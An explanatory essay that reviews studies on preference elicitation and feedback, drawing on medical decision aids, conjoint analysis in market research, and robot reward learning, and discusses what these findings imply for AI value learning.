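A patient decision aid is a booklet, website or program that explains the options for a medical decision, with their benefits and harms. Many aids include a values clarification method, an exercise to help patients work out what matters to them. Patients might list pros and cons, rate the importance of each outcome, or divide a fixed number of points among the outcomes. In a method called decision analysis, a program then uses their answers to calculate how well each option fits their values.

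Suppose a woman with a painful knee divides 100 points, giving 70 to pain relief and 30 to a quick recovery. On a scale from 0 to 1, surgery scores 0.9 for pain relief and 0.3 for recovery, while medication scores 0.5 and 0.9.

Surgery: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

Medication: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

The aid shows her surgery as the better fit. She has not yet decided, so this implied choice is much closer to value learning than the ranking in the health surveys. But the aid is meant to help her decide, and researchers often count it as a success when her decision agrees with the model. If she rejects surgery, a value-learning system should instead consider changing its model of her.

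### The most promising feature in 2016

In *Effects of Design Features of Explicit Values Clarification Methods*, Witteman, Gavaruzzi and colleagues (2016) reviewed 20 evaluations of these exercises. All but one were randomised, and 12 involved people actually facing the decision. The reviewers concluded the most promising design feature was explicitly showing people the implications of their values, for example by displaying how well each option fits those values.

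The results were not very encouraging overall. The review counted a group of outcomes as positive if at least one was better with the exercise and none was worse.

| Outcome | Evaluations reporting it | Positive | No clear effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to decide, such as certainty and knowledge | 17 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| The decision, including its match with values | 15 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
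| Effects after the decision, such as regret | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The reviewers found that exercises that showed people what their stated preferences implied tended to have better results than exercises that did not, both for readiness to decide and for effects after the decision. However, only four evaluations had measured effects after the decision, and only three of the 20 had measured whether decisions matched people's values.

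The reviewers also compared separate studies of different decisions, such as knee surgery, prostate screening and hepatitis B vaccination. Researchers whose aids showed patients which option their stated preferences implied may have done other things better too. The reviewers compared several design features on three groups of outcomes, so one feature could easily have looked better by chance. They counted significant results without considering effect sizes, because the studies had measured such different things. They described their findings as exploratory and asked for experiments that directly test the effect of showing patients the implied option.

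One study in the review compared versions of the same exercise. Ninety men imagined that they had early prostate cancer, and at the end they saw the exercise with and without a summary of their responses. They preferred the version with the summary. This shows that people like this kind of display, but not that it helps them make better decisions.

Witteman and colleagues suggest two reasons why showing patients what their ratings imply might help. It may simply reassure them about an option they would have chosen anyway, or it may work like tossing a coin to make a decision and noticing whether the result is a relief or a disappointment. The second would be much more useful for value learning, since a disappointed patient has learned something about her preferences that her ratings left out.

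### An experiment with 2,033 people

*What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?* by Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020) provides a more direct test, reporting six online experiments with American adults. In the last and largest, researchers first asked 2,033 people whether they would rather die or have a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. Participants were then asked to imagine having colon cancer and to consider two treatments. The treatments differed only in that one carried a 4% chance of a colostomy and the other an additional 4% chance of death.

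Someone who would rather have a colostomy than die should therefore take the first treatment. Choosing the second means accepting a worse outcome at the same probability, which violates stochastic dominance. Even so, 22% of people who did no exercise chose a treatment that conflicted with their earlier answer.

The other participants did one of four exercises before choosing. In the standard exercise, they rated how much each outcome mattered. In one partly interactive version, they also seem to have had to divide a limited number of points between the outcomes. The other partly interactive version added a mathematical model that showed which treatment fitted their answers. The most interactive version included both additions.

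| Exercise before choosing | Choices that conflicted with stated values |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Standard | 23% |
| Partly interactive (two versions) | 17–18% |
| Most interactive | 14% |

With about 400 people in each group, the drop from 22% to 14% has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 13 percentage points. The effects of the two partly interactive versions are less certain but about the same size. Making people face the trade-off may therefore help as much as showing them the implied choice.

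Across the six experiments, ratings and lists of pros and cons reduced decisional conflict, which is how uncertain or uncomfortable people feel about a decision. But they didn't make people's choices match their stated values more often. This is a reason not to treat a user's comfort with a preference model as proof that the model is accurate.

### Why a match can be circular

The colostomy experiment measured the match between people's values and their treatment choices better than many trials could. The researchers asked about values in a separate question before the exercise, and simple logic determined which treatment matched the answer. But the match may still have improved because people followed advice.

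If a third of the people who would otherwise have chosen the conflicting treatment followed the program's advice instead, and that advice matched their earlier answer, the share of conflicting choices would fall from 22% to about 15%. That is close to the result for the most interactive exercise, and it could happen without anyone learning about their own values. Witteman and colleagues also assumed that people's values were valid and stayed the same during the experiment. If someone changed her mind about a colostomy while thinking about the treatments, the researchers would have recorded a conflict where there was none.

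The problem is worse when the same ratings produce both the advice and the measure of whether the choice matches the patient's values. Suppose the woman with the painful knee gave pain relief 70 points because it hurt badly that morning, but on most days she would give it 30. With 30 points for pain relief and 70 for recovery, medication would score 0.78 and surgery 0.48. If she follows the aid's advice and has surgery, the researchers will record a perfect match between her values and her choice, even though it shows only that she followed her mistaken ratings.

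Now suppose that her ratings were right, but that she cares for her husband and can't leave him alone for weeks while she recovers. She sees that the program ranks surgery first, realises that it hasn't accounted for her husband's care, and chooses medication. The researchers will record a mismatch. But a value-learning system needs corrections like hers, because they reveal missing features. A system trained to maximise the match would learn to discourage them.

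The values people state can also depend on the method used to elicit them. In one trial in the 2016 review, researchers randomly assigned 920 adults to one of three methods for thinking about bowel cancer screening. Among those who rated and ranked the attributes of the tests, 70% named reducing their risk as the most important, compared with 49% of those who made a series of choices between hypothetical tests and 55% of those who read a table of pros and cons. The method made no difference to which screening test people preferred. The measured match between values and choices could therefore have changed because of the method alone.

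### Whether the verdict survived

Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) returned to the question in *Clarifying Values*, a meta-analysis of trials of 43 exercises. Eleven of the trials reported how many people made choices that conflicted with their values. On average, the exercises reduced that number by 4 in every 100 people (95% interval 2 to 6). Decision analysis did better than the other methods.

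This seems to support the 2016 verdict, since decision analysis by definition calculates how well each option fits a person's values. But when the reviewers directly compared exercises that showed people the implications of their values with exercises that didn't, they found no significant difference, though eleven trials may be too few to detect one. The few trials that compared one exercise with another somewhat favoured exercises that showed people how well the options fitted their values.

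The reviewers noted that decision analysis may have an advantage because the method resembles the way researchers measure success. They added that hypothetical decisions had heavily influenced their main results, and some of the evidence came from the colon cancer experiments. But in a trial of 407 parents considering a flu vaccine for their child, decision analysis had no effect on whether choices matched values.

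The most recent review, *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (2026), is more sceptical. Van Til, Peay and colleagues examined 50 studies of exercises that measure preferences numerically and called the evidence on their effectiveness sparse and mixed. They could not conclude that giving people more personalised information about their preferences makes their choices match those preferences more often.

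Eleven of the studies compared the choice implied by people's answers with the treatment they intended to have or actually had. Only two of these measured people's intentions both before and after the exercise, and both found a closer match afterwards. One was the colon cancer study. The other involved women considering hormone therapy, who rated what mattered to them but saw no results from their ratings, so seeing an implied choice can't explain the closer match.

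This review doesn't refute the earlier verdict. It covered a different range of methods, ended its search in April 2023, and did not grade the quality of the studies. It is still reasonable to hypothesize that showing people what their preferences imply helps. The best evidence comes from online experiments about a hypothetical illness, where the measure of success may partly reflect people following advice.

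Later regret is a less circular measure because it doesn't depend on the ratings that went into the model, but a patient may regret a sensible choice that turned out badly. The trials in the 2021 review had mixed results. Decision analysis reduced regret among 156 people with newly diagnosed prostate cancer. An exercise that adapted its questions to earlier answers reduced regret among 743 people with the same disease, but a similar exercise did not reduce it among 374 women with abnormal uterine bleeding. These trials compared people who did an exercise with people who did not, so they can't show how much seeing the implied choice contributed.

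## Does feedback help conjoint analysis predict choices?

Market researchers' main method is conjoint analysis, which uses people's choices between whole products to estimate how much they value each feature. Market researchers routinely test their models on held-out choices, which most of the health studies did not do. If feedback makes a preference model more accurate, these tests should be able to detect it.

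### Part-worths and held-out choices

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a woman values in a phone. The phones differ in battery life (one day or two), camera (basic or good) and price (£200, £300 or £400). That makes 12 possible phones and 66 possible pairs. The woman judges ten of these pairs, and the researcher uses her answers to estimate a part-worth for each level of each attribute. A part-worth is the value she puts on that level compared with a baseline level of the same attribute, which is set to zero.

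| Attribute | Level | Part-worth |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | One day | 0 |
| | Two days | 1.8 |
| Camera | Basic | 0 |
| | Good | 0.5 |
| Price | £200 | 0 |
| | £300 | −0.5 |
| | £400 | −1.6 |

The model can now compare phones she hasn't judged. Phone A has a two-day battery, a basic camera and a price of £300, so it scores 1.8 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.3. Phone B has a one-day battery, a good camera and a price of £200, so it scores 0.5. The implied choice is A, and under the logistic rule she should pick it about 69% of the time.

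To test this prediction, the researcher asks her to choose between A and B but doesn't use her answer to fit the model. If she picks A, the prediction is a hit. Market researchers use "hit rate" to mean the share of these held-out choices that the model predicts correctly. Even if the model's probabilities are accurate, predictions like this one will be wrong 31% of the time.

Commercial software has made this test easy to run. Conjointly's *What are holdout choice sets and holdout respondents?* explains that the survey company's program can hold out one set of options from a random half of respondents and predict each person's missing choice from their own estimated preferences. It does this only for surveys with at least 50 respondents. The program draws a new random group each time it fits the model, so the hit rate can shift slightly when a researcher recalculates the same report.

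Businesses often care more about market share than about individuals. Sawtooth Software, which makes conjoint programs, advises that researchers and their clients can have more confidence in a model if it predicts the group's overall choices fairly well in two held-out tasks. That test would be too easy for value learning. If 50 of 100 people choose phone A and the model predicts that the other 50 will, it gets the market share exactly right even though its prediction for every person is wrong.

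An individual hit rate can be high even when the model lacks a feature that matters. If the woman has small hands and can't use a large phone, size will matter when she goes to a shop. But the survey never mentions size, so size affects neither the choices used to fit the model nor the ones held out. Held-out choices can reveal the gap only if they involve real products, or at least descriptions that include features the model leaves out.

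### Adaptive conjoint analysis

If everyone gets the same questions, some of the questions will be pointless. For example, a woman who would never pay £400 for a phone may keep being asked about £400 phones. Adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA) therefore estimates her part-worths during the interview. She first rates the levels of each attribute and says how much the differences between them matter, which gives the program rough estimates. It then shows her two products and asks how strongly she prefers one to the other. After each answer, the program updates its estimates and looks for another pair that she should like about equally.

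She sees only the products and the rating scales, not her part-worths or the program's predictions. But the program chooses each pair because it predicts that she will like the two products about equally. When she says she strongly prefers the phone on the left, she is correcting that prediction without knowing it. ACA resembles the loop in this respect, except that it never shows her an implied choice. The advantage is that she can't simply approve the program's prediction, but she also can't look at the model and say that it lacks something.

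*The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* tested several such methods in a large national study, measuring both individual hit rates and errors in predicted market shares. Models that combined different kinds of questions consistently predicted choices better than models that used only one. When people had no warm-up tasks, ACA, which combines ratings with paired comparisons, did better than a method that relied on complete product descriptions.

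In contrast, people's stated priorities added almost nothing to predictions in Chen and colleagues' study of AI responses. One possible reason for the difference is that the ratings in conjoint analysis concern the same concrete features as the choices. A two-day battery means much the same thing in a rating as in a choice, whereas "factual" could mean many things.

### Making choices before describing preferences

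Warm-up tasks matter, which suggests that people work out some of their preferences during the interview. Hauser, Dong and Ding (2014) tested this with cars and mobile phones in *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*. The products were realistically complicated, with 53 possible features and levels for the cars and 22 for the phones.

In the car study, which UNSW BusinessThink's *Are your customers revealing their true preferences?* describes, 204 American consumers had a chance to win a car that matched their answers. Everyone did three tasks, in an order that varied between people:

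- a conjoint task, in which they made choices between cars
- Casemap, a structured exercise in which they rated how much they valued each feature
- an email to a friend who would act as their agent and choose the car if they won.

A week later, they chose from a new set of cars, and the researchers checked how well each task had predicted those choices. According to Dong, most people would have nearly forgotten their earlier answers by then. The wait ranged from one to three weeks across the two markets.

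The emails predicted later choices better when people wrote them after the conjoint or Casemap task rather than before it. Hauser and colleagues also found that describing preferences too early made people worse at describing them later, even after they had had a chance to reflect. In the Hong Kong phone study, people tended to hold on to their early statements. Dong suggests that this could be due to how short-term memory works, or to a determination to stick with a decision.

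UNSW BusinessThink gives the example of Maria, who planned to replace her old Ford with a sporty, moderately priced coupe with a sunroof. That description suggested a Hyundai, a Nissan or an Infiniti. After reading about the cars available, she found that she preferred a secondhand BMW or Audi, and when her Ford gave out she bought an Audi. A model based on her first description would have predicted the wrong car, even though the description was sincere.

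Free descriptions can still be very useful. *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules* (Ding, Hauser and colleagues, 2011) found that such emails were better than either Casemap or a weighted sum fitted to people's choices at predicting which cars they would consider. An email can contain a rule such as "nothing without a sunroof", which a weighted sum handles badly. The 2014 paper appears to draw on the same car study, so the two are not independent evidence. Together they suggest that written descriptions are informative if people write them after making some difficult choices.

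The order effect may have occurred because realistic choices helped people discover what they wanted, as Hauser and colleagues argue. But the earlier tasks also showed people a long list of features, which may simply have reminded them to mention the ones they cared about. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) gives some support to the first explanation, since it found that facing trade-offs and making choices made preferences more stable. Either explanation would justify the same order of questions for predicting choices.

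The car study didn't test feedback from a model, because nobody in it saw what their answers implied, but it does bear on when to give such feedback. If an analyst starts by asking the flat-hunter what matters to her, she may later defend her answer even after seeing flats that should change her mind. It would be safer to let her choose between realistic flats first, then ask her to describe her preferences or comment on the model's description of them. This risk seems to apply mainly to free descriptions, though, since people also state what they value in Casemap, and it worked well as a warm-up.

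### How adaptive questions can bias the estimates

In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) studied adaptive interviews that ask people to compare nearly tied options. Using formal models, simulations and real data, they found that these interviews overestimate small part-worths relative to large ones.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the flat-hunter would pay £50 a month for a balcony and £30 for a parking space. When asked, she gives a figure for the balcony that is equally likely to be £40 too high or £40 too low, and the correct figure for the parking space.

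1. The program asks how much more she would pay for a flat with only a balcony than for one with only a parking space. The true difference is £20. She therefore says either that the balcony is worth £60 more, or that the parking space is worth £20 more.
2. The program looks for the next near tie. It can compare a flat that has one of these features with a flat that has neither, and it picks the feature that now seems less valuable.
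3. If she said the balcony was worth £60 more, the program asks about parking. She says £30, and the program concludes that the balcony is worth £30 + £60 = £90.
4. If she said parking was worth £20 more, the program asks about the balcony. She says £50, and the program concludes that parking is worth £50 + £20 = £70.

| First answer | Estimate for balcony | Estimate for parking |
|---|---|---|
| Balcony worth £60 more | £90 | £30 |
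| Parking worth £20 more | £50 | £70 |
| Average of the two | £70 | £50 |
| True value | £50 | £30 |

Both averages are £20 too high, an error of 40% for the balcony and 67% for parking, so parking looks more important relative to the balcony than it is. This happens because her first error determines the next question. Whichever feature the error favours, the program asks about the other one, so it never corrects the exaggeration. If the program had always asked about parking second, its estimate for the balcony would have been £90 or £10, which average to the correct £50.

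The technical appendix (2004) to Hauser and Toubia's paper proves the general result for two features with two levels each, showing that the estimated part-worths are too high and that the smaller one is proportionally further off. Hauser and Toubia warn that companies could make bad decisions as a result. A landlord might build parking spaces when balconies would have attracted more tenants. They also question whether near ties are worth asking about. In one set of real data, people's errors on these questions were at least as large as on questions fixed in advance.

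### When Bayesian fitting avoids the bias

*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* defends adaptive questions on the grounds that a Bayesian analyst can ignore how the program chose them. The probability of the whole interview, given a person's weights w, is

p(first answer | w) × p(second question | first answer) × p(second answer | w, second question)

The program's choice of the second question depends on her weights only through her first answer, so the middle term is the same for every possible w and cancels out in Bayes' rule. Two people who gave the same answers to the same questions should get the same estimates, whether a program chose the questions or they came from a fixed list.

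The averages in the table may still be wrong. Suppose she has said £60 and then £30, and the analyst knows that her first answer is £40 too high or too low. The balcony must be worth either £50 or £130. An analyst who thinks these equally likely will estimate £90, as before. But if the analyst knows that £50 is nine times as common as £130 among people like her, the estimate drops to 0.9 × £50 + 0.1 × £130 = £58. With the same odds for parking (£30 against £110), the average error for each feature falls from £20 to £4.

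The estimates depend heavily on the prior, so it has to be roughly right. Someone who really would pay £130 for a balcony will get too low an estimate. If the prior matches the population, these errors cancel out across people, though not for each person. The model's form also has to be right, as with any fitting method.

The analyst also needs to use every answer that influenced the questions. Suppose a program uses a person's opening ratings to choose pairs, and the analyst later drops the ratings and fits the model only to her answers about the pairs. The choice of questions then depends on the ratings, which are related to her weights but missing from the analysis. The middle term no longer cancels, and the bias can return.

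Checking people's answers can cause a similar problem. Suppose parking is worth £30 to the flat-hunter, but she says £20 half the time and £40 the other half. The model predicts £20, so the analyst asks "are you sure?" only when she says £40, and records her second answer instead. Half the recorded answers are then £20 and the other half average £30, so the overall average is £25. That is closer to the model's prediction, though she never changed her mind. Asking again after every answer would bring the average back to £30. An AI system that queries only the answers that contradict its model will likewise tend to confirm that model.

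### Letting people set their own part-worths

A researcher can ask people for their part-worths directly instead of estimating them from choices. Online elicitation of personal utility functions (OPUF) does this for states of health. In *How well do participants understand the questions asked*, Peasgood, Devlin and colleagues (2025) studied a version that covers nine aspects of health and wellbeing, including pain, loneliness and getting around, each with five levels.

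The participant first ranks the nine problems at their worst. She then gives 100 points to fixing the worst one and scores the other improvements against it. Next, she rates each problem's intermediate levels on a scale from 0 (the worst level) to 100 (the best). Finally, she says whether being dead is better or worse than having all nine problems at their worst, and places the better of the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

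Suppose for simplicity that there are only three problems. She gives 100 points to relieving pain, 60 to getting around and 40 to loneliness, so pain has a weight of 100/200 = 0.5. She rates the middle level of pain at 50, or 0.5. Someone with that level of pain and no other problem loses 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and scores 0.75. If she places being dead at 20, that score becomes (0.75 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.69, on the scale used for EQ-5D-5L values.

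OPUF produces a complete preference model for each person, which the EQ-5D-5L surveys could not do from ten answers per person. Participants also work directly with the numbers in the model. If people could do this reliably, an analyst could show them a fitted model and ask them to adjust it.

Peasgood and colleagues watched 27 British adults, aged 22 to 79, think aloud as they did the survey. In 18 of the interviews, they found at least one misunderstanding so serious that the answers could not reflect what the person wanted.

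| Task | Interviews with a serious misunderstanding |
|---|---|
| Ranking the problems | 19% |
| Scoring improvements | 30% |
| Rating the levels | 56% |
| Placing "dead" on the scale | 48% |
| Choosing between "dead" and the worst state | 0% |

Most of the trouble came from the scales. Some people thought that "no problems" should be 0, not 100. Others gave an improvement 100 points because it would be a 100% improvement, regardless of how much it mattered to them. A few answered about their own current health. Only the task that asked for a simple choice caused no serious misunderstandings.

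The survey did include one kind of feedback. If someone rated a worse level as high as a better one, or higher, she saw a box describing the conflict and inviting her to check her ratings. Four people sorted out the scale, either by themselves or after seeing the box. Another nine stayed confused about its direction. Five of them stopped and asked for help, and the other four ignored the box and carried on. The box correctly identified the conflict, but it was little use to people who didn't understand the scale.

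Automatic checks would also have missed many of the mistakes. The standard analysis removes people who reverse the scale for at least three problems, or who answer 100 in the final task, but it can't detect someone who consistently uses the scale to mean the wrong thing. Asking people whether they understood doesn't solve this, since one man called the survey "all really simple and intuitive" after getting the scale backwards.

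A study of 27 people can't give precise error rates, and being watched may have changed how they answered. The interviewers also stepped in at times, and some people might have resolved their confusion without that help. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to trust a number someone enters more than one fitted to their choices. Peasgood and colleagues recommend having interviewers guide people through the tasks, and suggest that feedback throughout the survey could help.

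Implied choices might be better feedback here than warnings about ratings. Someone who has reversed the loneliness scale could read "Your answers mean that you would rather be lonely most of the time than only occasionally" and reject it without understanding the scale. Nobody in the interviews saw such a sentence, so this is only a reasonable guess.

### The comparison that would settle it

None of these studies measured whether feedback from a fitted model improves predictions, as none compared held-out accuracy before and after people corrected their part-worths or predicted choices. Hauser and colleagues tested predictions on later choices but didn't show people a model. Peasgood and colleagues studied what participants understood in the OPUF interviews, where participants set their own part-worths, but didn't test predictions.

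A conjoint study could measure the effect of feedback fairly easily. Everyone would first answer the same set of choice questions. One random group would then see the choices implied by their own models and correct them. A second group would spend the same amount of time on more ordinary questions, because almost any extra information should improve a model. A third could see sham feedback, taken from someone else's model, to show how much of the effect comes from reconsidering any prediction. A week or more later, all three groups would choose between products with features the original survey left out.

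The study wouldn't have to be very large. Each group would need to make about 1,250 held-out choices for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 70% to 75%. With ten choices per person, that is about 125 people in each group, and somewhat more in practice because one person's choices tend to be similar.

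## What happens when a robot shows a person what it has learned?

Robotics research comes closer to making the missing comparison. A researcher can show someone what a robot has learned, let them respond, and then measure whether the robot's model has improved. One recent experiment did this and found no benefit from watching the robot. Telling people which feature was uncertain in the robot's model did help.

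A robot's preference model is usually called a reward function. It scores whole courses of action, called trajectories, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. People can teach it in several ways. In a comparison, a person picks one of two trajectories the robot shows her. In a demonstration, she does the task herself, often by guiding the robot's arm by hand. In a correction, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it, she replaces an imperfect trajectory with a better one. She can do this by pushing the robot, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* describes earlier methods that treat each push as evidence about the reward function and immediately adjust its weights.

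For a robot, an implied choice is a rollout, a run of behaviour that follows the learned reward function. Someone watching a rollout can see that the robot is about to drop a plate without understanding the function's weights. But a rollout combines every feature in a single movement, so a good one is only weak evidence that the weights are right. On a clear table, a robot can carry plates low and also stack them neatly. It will do both whether its reward function weights height five times as heavily as stacking or the reverse. The two functions will produce different behaviour only when an obstacle makes it impossible to do both.

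### When a good question misleads

Suppose a robot arm is learning to put away dishes. Its owner wants it to stack them, and to carry them close to the table so that they won't break if they fall. After she has answered a few questions, the robot's model has little uncertainty about stacking but is still uncertain about height. Active learning would choose the most informative question about height. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that this question might compare a trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and so never stacks them. The owner's answer will help the robot learn about height, but she will probably conclude that it still hasn't learned to stack.

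They model her reasoning with Bayes' rule. She thinks a question is more likely if the trajectories in it resemble what the robot has learned:

P(question | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

Here z gives the average and standard deviation of each feature of the behaviour the robot would now produce, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the features in the question.

In their example, the robot has learned to stack perfectly (a stacking distance of 0, with no variation), while height averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that stacking is also uncertain, with an average distance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the formula's constant is the same in both cases, her beliefs will change like this:

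| Question | Stacking distances shown | Average heights shown | Her probability that the robot has learned to stack | After three such questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative | 0 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 38% | 18% |
| Informative and revealing | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 62% | 82% |

After three of the most informative questions, she is 82% sure of something false. In the other kind of question, one trajectory stays low, while the other starts high and comes down to stack the dishes. The heights differ a little less, so her answer is a little less informative, but she can see that both trajectories end with a neat stack.

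Habibian and colleagues combine the two aims in one objective:

value of a question = information gain + λ × her probability for what the robot has actually learned

The designer chooses λ. Suppose the two questions in the table have information gains of 0.5 and 0.4 bits. With λ at 1, they score 0.88 and 1.02, so the robot asks the second question, which is more revealing. With λ at 0.2, they score 0.58 and 0.52, so it asks the first, which is more informative.

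As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so the second term increasingly determines which question it asks next. Habibian and colleagues prove that the robot eventually chooses questions only to show the person what it has learned, provided her preferences stay fixed and her answers always match them.

### Understanding the robot and teaching it

People seem able to tell from a robot's questions what it has learned. In an online study by Habibian and colleagues, 50 people watched a robot arm ask about its height, its distance from a ball, and whether it should finish above a bowl. They saw six sets of three questions and rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot understood each feature. On average, they correctly distinguished the features it had learned from those it hadn't (p < .001). All the questions were of the most revealing kind, so the study didn't compare them with informative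 ones. The researchers had also set in advance what the robot knew, so nobody was teaching it.

The researchers then simulated 100 users, who each answered 20 questions from a robot arm or a self-driving car. Users found out no more about the robot's learning from purely informative questions than from random ones. The robot learned about as slowly from purely revealing questions as from random ones. With the combined method, the robot learned as fast as it did from the informative questions, and users found out as much as they did from the revealing ones. However, the simulated users interpreted questions with the same formula that the robot used to choose them, so the result about understanding followed largely from the design of the simulation.

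Ten people then taught a real robot to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects. Each did every task twice, once with purely informative questions and once with the combined method, and answered eight questions each time. They found the combined method's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused (p < .01 for all three). At the end, the robot carried out what it had learned, and the participants rated how well this matched their preferences. These ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods (p = .233).

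People understood the robot better, but there is no evidence that it learned better. The study had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in how well the robot learned.

The researchers then tested whether this understanding is useful in practice, with a second group of ten people. In the sorting task, they secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions from the combined method, people recognised that the robot had learned the shelf and the position on the shelf, but not the cup. After twelve purely informative questions, they were unsure about all three.

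In the stacking task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. People who got the combined questions stopped after about six, while those who got purely informative ones answered all twelve without ever trusting the robot. Answering six fewer questions is a benefit, even if the reward function is no more accurate.

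In these studies, people could choose either trajectory or say "I don't know", but they could not reject both. If the robot had confidently learned to stack the dishes in the wrong place, a revealing question would have shown two trajectories that both ended there. The owner would have seen the mistake but could not have reported it. If she could also answer "neither, because...", the question would show her an implied choice that she could correct.

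### Watching the robot or hearing what it is unsure about

The closest thing to a direct test of rollouts comes from *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Merker and colleagues had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table. They told participants what to aim for: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and people. The robot started with a fixed set of demonstrations that gave it too little guidance about one of these goals. It then asked for three more demonstrations in one of three ways:

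- With no guidance, it simply asked the person to show it how to move the mug.
- With a rollout, it first moved the mug as its current reward function implied, then asked to be shown how best to do it.
- With an explanation, it named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked for demonstrations that focused on that feature.

Every participant tried all three, in varying order, and did two tasks with each. The neglected feature was the distance to a person in one task and the distance to a laptop in the other. The researchers then refitted the reward function and scored the trajectories it rated highest against the true goals, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst trajectories.

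| Before asking, the robot... | Change in reward | Average workload (0 to 100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| showed a rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The type of request made a clear difference (F(2, 22) = 14.94, p < .001). Naming the feature worked better than no guidance (t = 6.31) or a rollout (t = 6.06; both p < .001). A rollout was no better than no guidance (p = .966). Based on the standard errors implied by these tests, any benefit from rollouts was no more than about 0.015, less than half the advantage of naming the feature. Neither workload nor preferences differed significantly.

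The gains were small, about 2% of the scale. In the other two conditions, new demonstrations made the reward function slightly worse.

### Why naming the feature helped

One possible reason is that people who watched the rollout couldn't tell what was wrong with it. When the researchers asked what they had emphasised in their demonstrations, they often named a feature the robot had already learned. People who had heard the explanation overwhelmingly said they had emphasised the right feature.

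However, their demonstrations of that feature were hardly any better. In the task about keeping away from a person, the average score for distance was 0.418 with an explanation, 0.412 with no guidance and 0.393 with a rollout. The bigger change was that people were less consistent on the features the robot hadn't named. For example, the standard deviation of the distance to the laptop was about three times as large as in the other conditions.

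The robot could make use of this because it knew what people were concentrating on. Its model of a demonstration gives each feature its own level of care:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the value of a feature, θᵢ is its weight in the reward function, and βᵢ is how carefully the person attended to it. After naming the laptop, the robot assumed a high β for the laptop in the new demonstrations and a low β for every other feature. It assumed the reverse for the original demonstrations. The laptop's weight therefore came mainly from the new demonstrations, and the other weights mainly from the original ones.

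Without this adjustment, the explanation did not help. When the researchers treated all demonstrations alike, the change in reward fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the adjustment in every condition, the three conditions no longer differed significantly (all p ≥ .183), although the trend still favoured the explanation.

Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies the adjustment, because there is no basis for assuming that people are attending to a particular feature unless the robot has named it. But if the adjustment brings most of the gain even when that assumption is unjustified, much of the improvement may come from a better way of fitting the data rather than from anything people learned. Twelve people are too few to determine how much each contributed.

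Either way, the experiment suggests that when a robot shows only an implied choice, the person has to guess which feature caused the behaviour, and the robot has to guess which feature her response is about. When the AI assistant's user gave bedtime as her reason, the analyst no longer had to guess. The robot did something similar when it told the person in advance which feature its demonstration was about.

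People can respond differently when a robot names a feature it is uncertain about. When the robot said it was uncertain about the laptop, some people showed it how to work at a safe distance, while others moved the mug as far away as possible. These demonstrations shifted the weight the robot gave the laptop in opposite directions. Merker and colleagues suggest combining the name with a picture of the behaviour, but nobody in the study received both. A combined display might also suit more people, since five of the 12 participants preferred the rollout. One of them liked being able to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory".

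The conditions also favoured the explanation in one respect, because the researchers made sure it always named the right feature. Outside the experiment, the robot would have to find that feature itself. It would look for features that vary a lot across a person's demonstrations, on the assumption that people keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. In simulations, this method recovered the true reward with fewer demonstrations than asking about features at random. A real robot will sometimes name the wrong feature and direct people's attention away from the one that matters.

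Like *Asking Smarter Questions*, this study gave participants their goals, so it can't show whether a rollout helps people discover what they want. For example, someone might not realise she cares about keeping drinks away from laptops until she sees a full mug pass over one.

### What the rollout condition left out

The robot's algorithm treated demonstrations given after a rollout like any others. But someone who changes a rollout, like the user who moved a notification to nine o'clock, shows only that she prefers her version to the original, not that her version is ideal. Ignoring that comparison may explain some of the rollout's apparent failure.

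*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* analyses 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it moved objects and could stop it at any time. One model learned from how people corrected the robot, assuming that they preferred the corrected movement to the original. Another learned from when they stepped in, assuming that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until then.

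The comparisons between movements were especially good for working out where the person wanted the object to go. The timing was better for predicting how soon she would intervene, with an average error of about a second. A model that combined the two did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections it had not been trained on.

All 876 cases ended in a correction, so the models predicted when people would intervene, not whether they would. The robot also did not use what the models had learned to change its behaviour. The study therefore shows that reactions to a rollout contain useful information about preferences, but it did not test whether using that information would reduce later corrections.

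### Judging behaviour that hasn't happened

Some behaviour, such as a delivery robot falling downstairs, is too dangerous to carry out just so that a person can judge it. ReQueST, a method from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), has people judge simulated behaviour instead. It uses a model of how the world responds to the robot's actions to generate four kinds of trajectory: those the current reward function scores highest, those it scores lowest, those whose scores are most uncertain, and those least like any the person has already judged.

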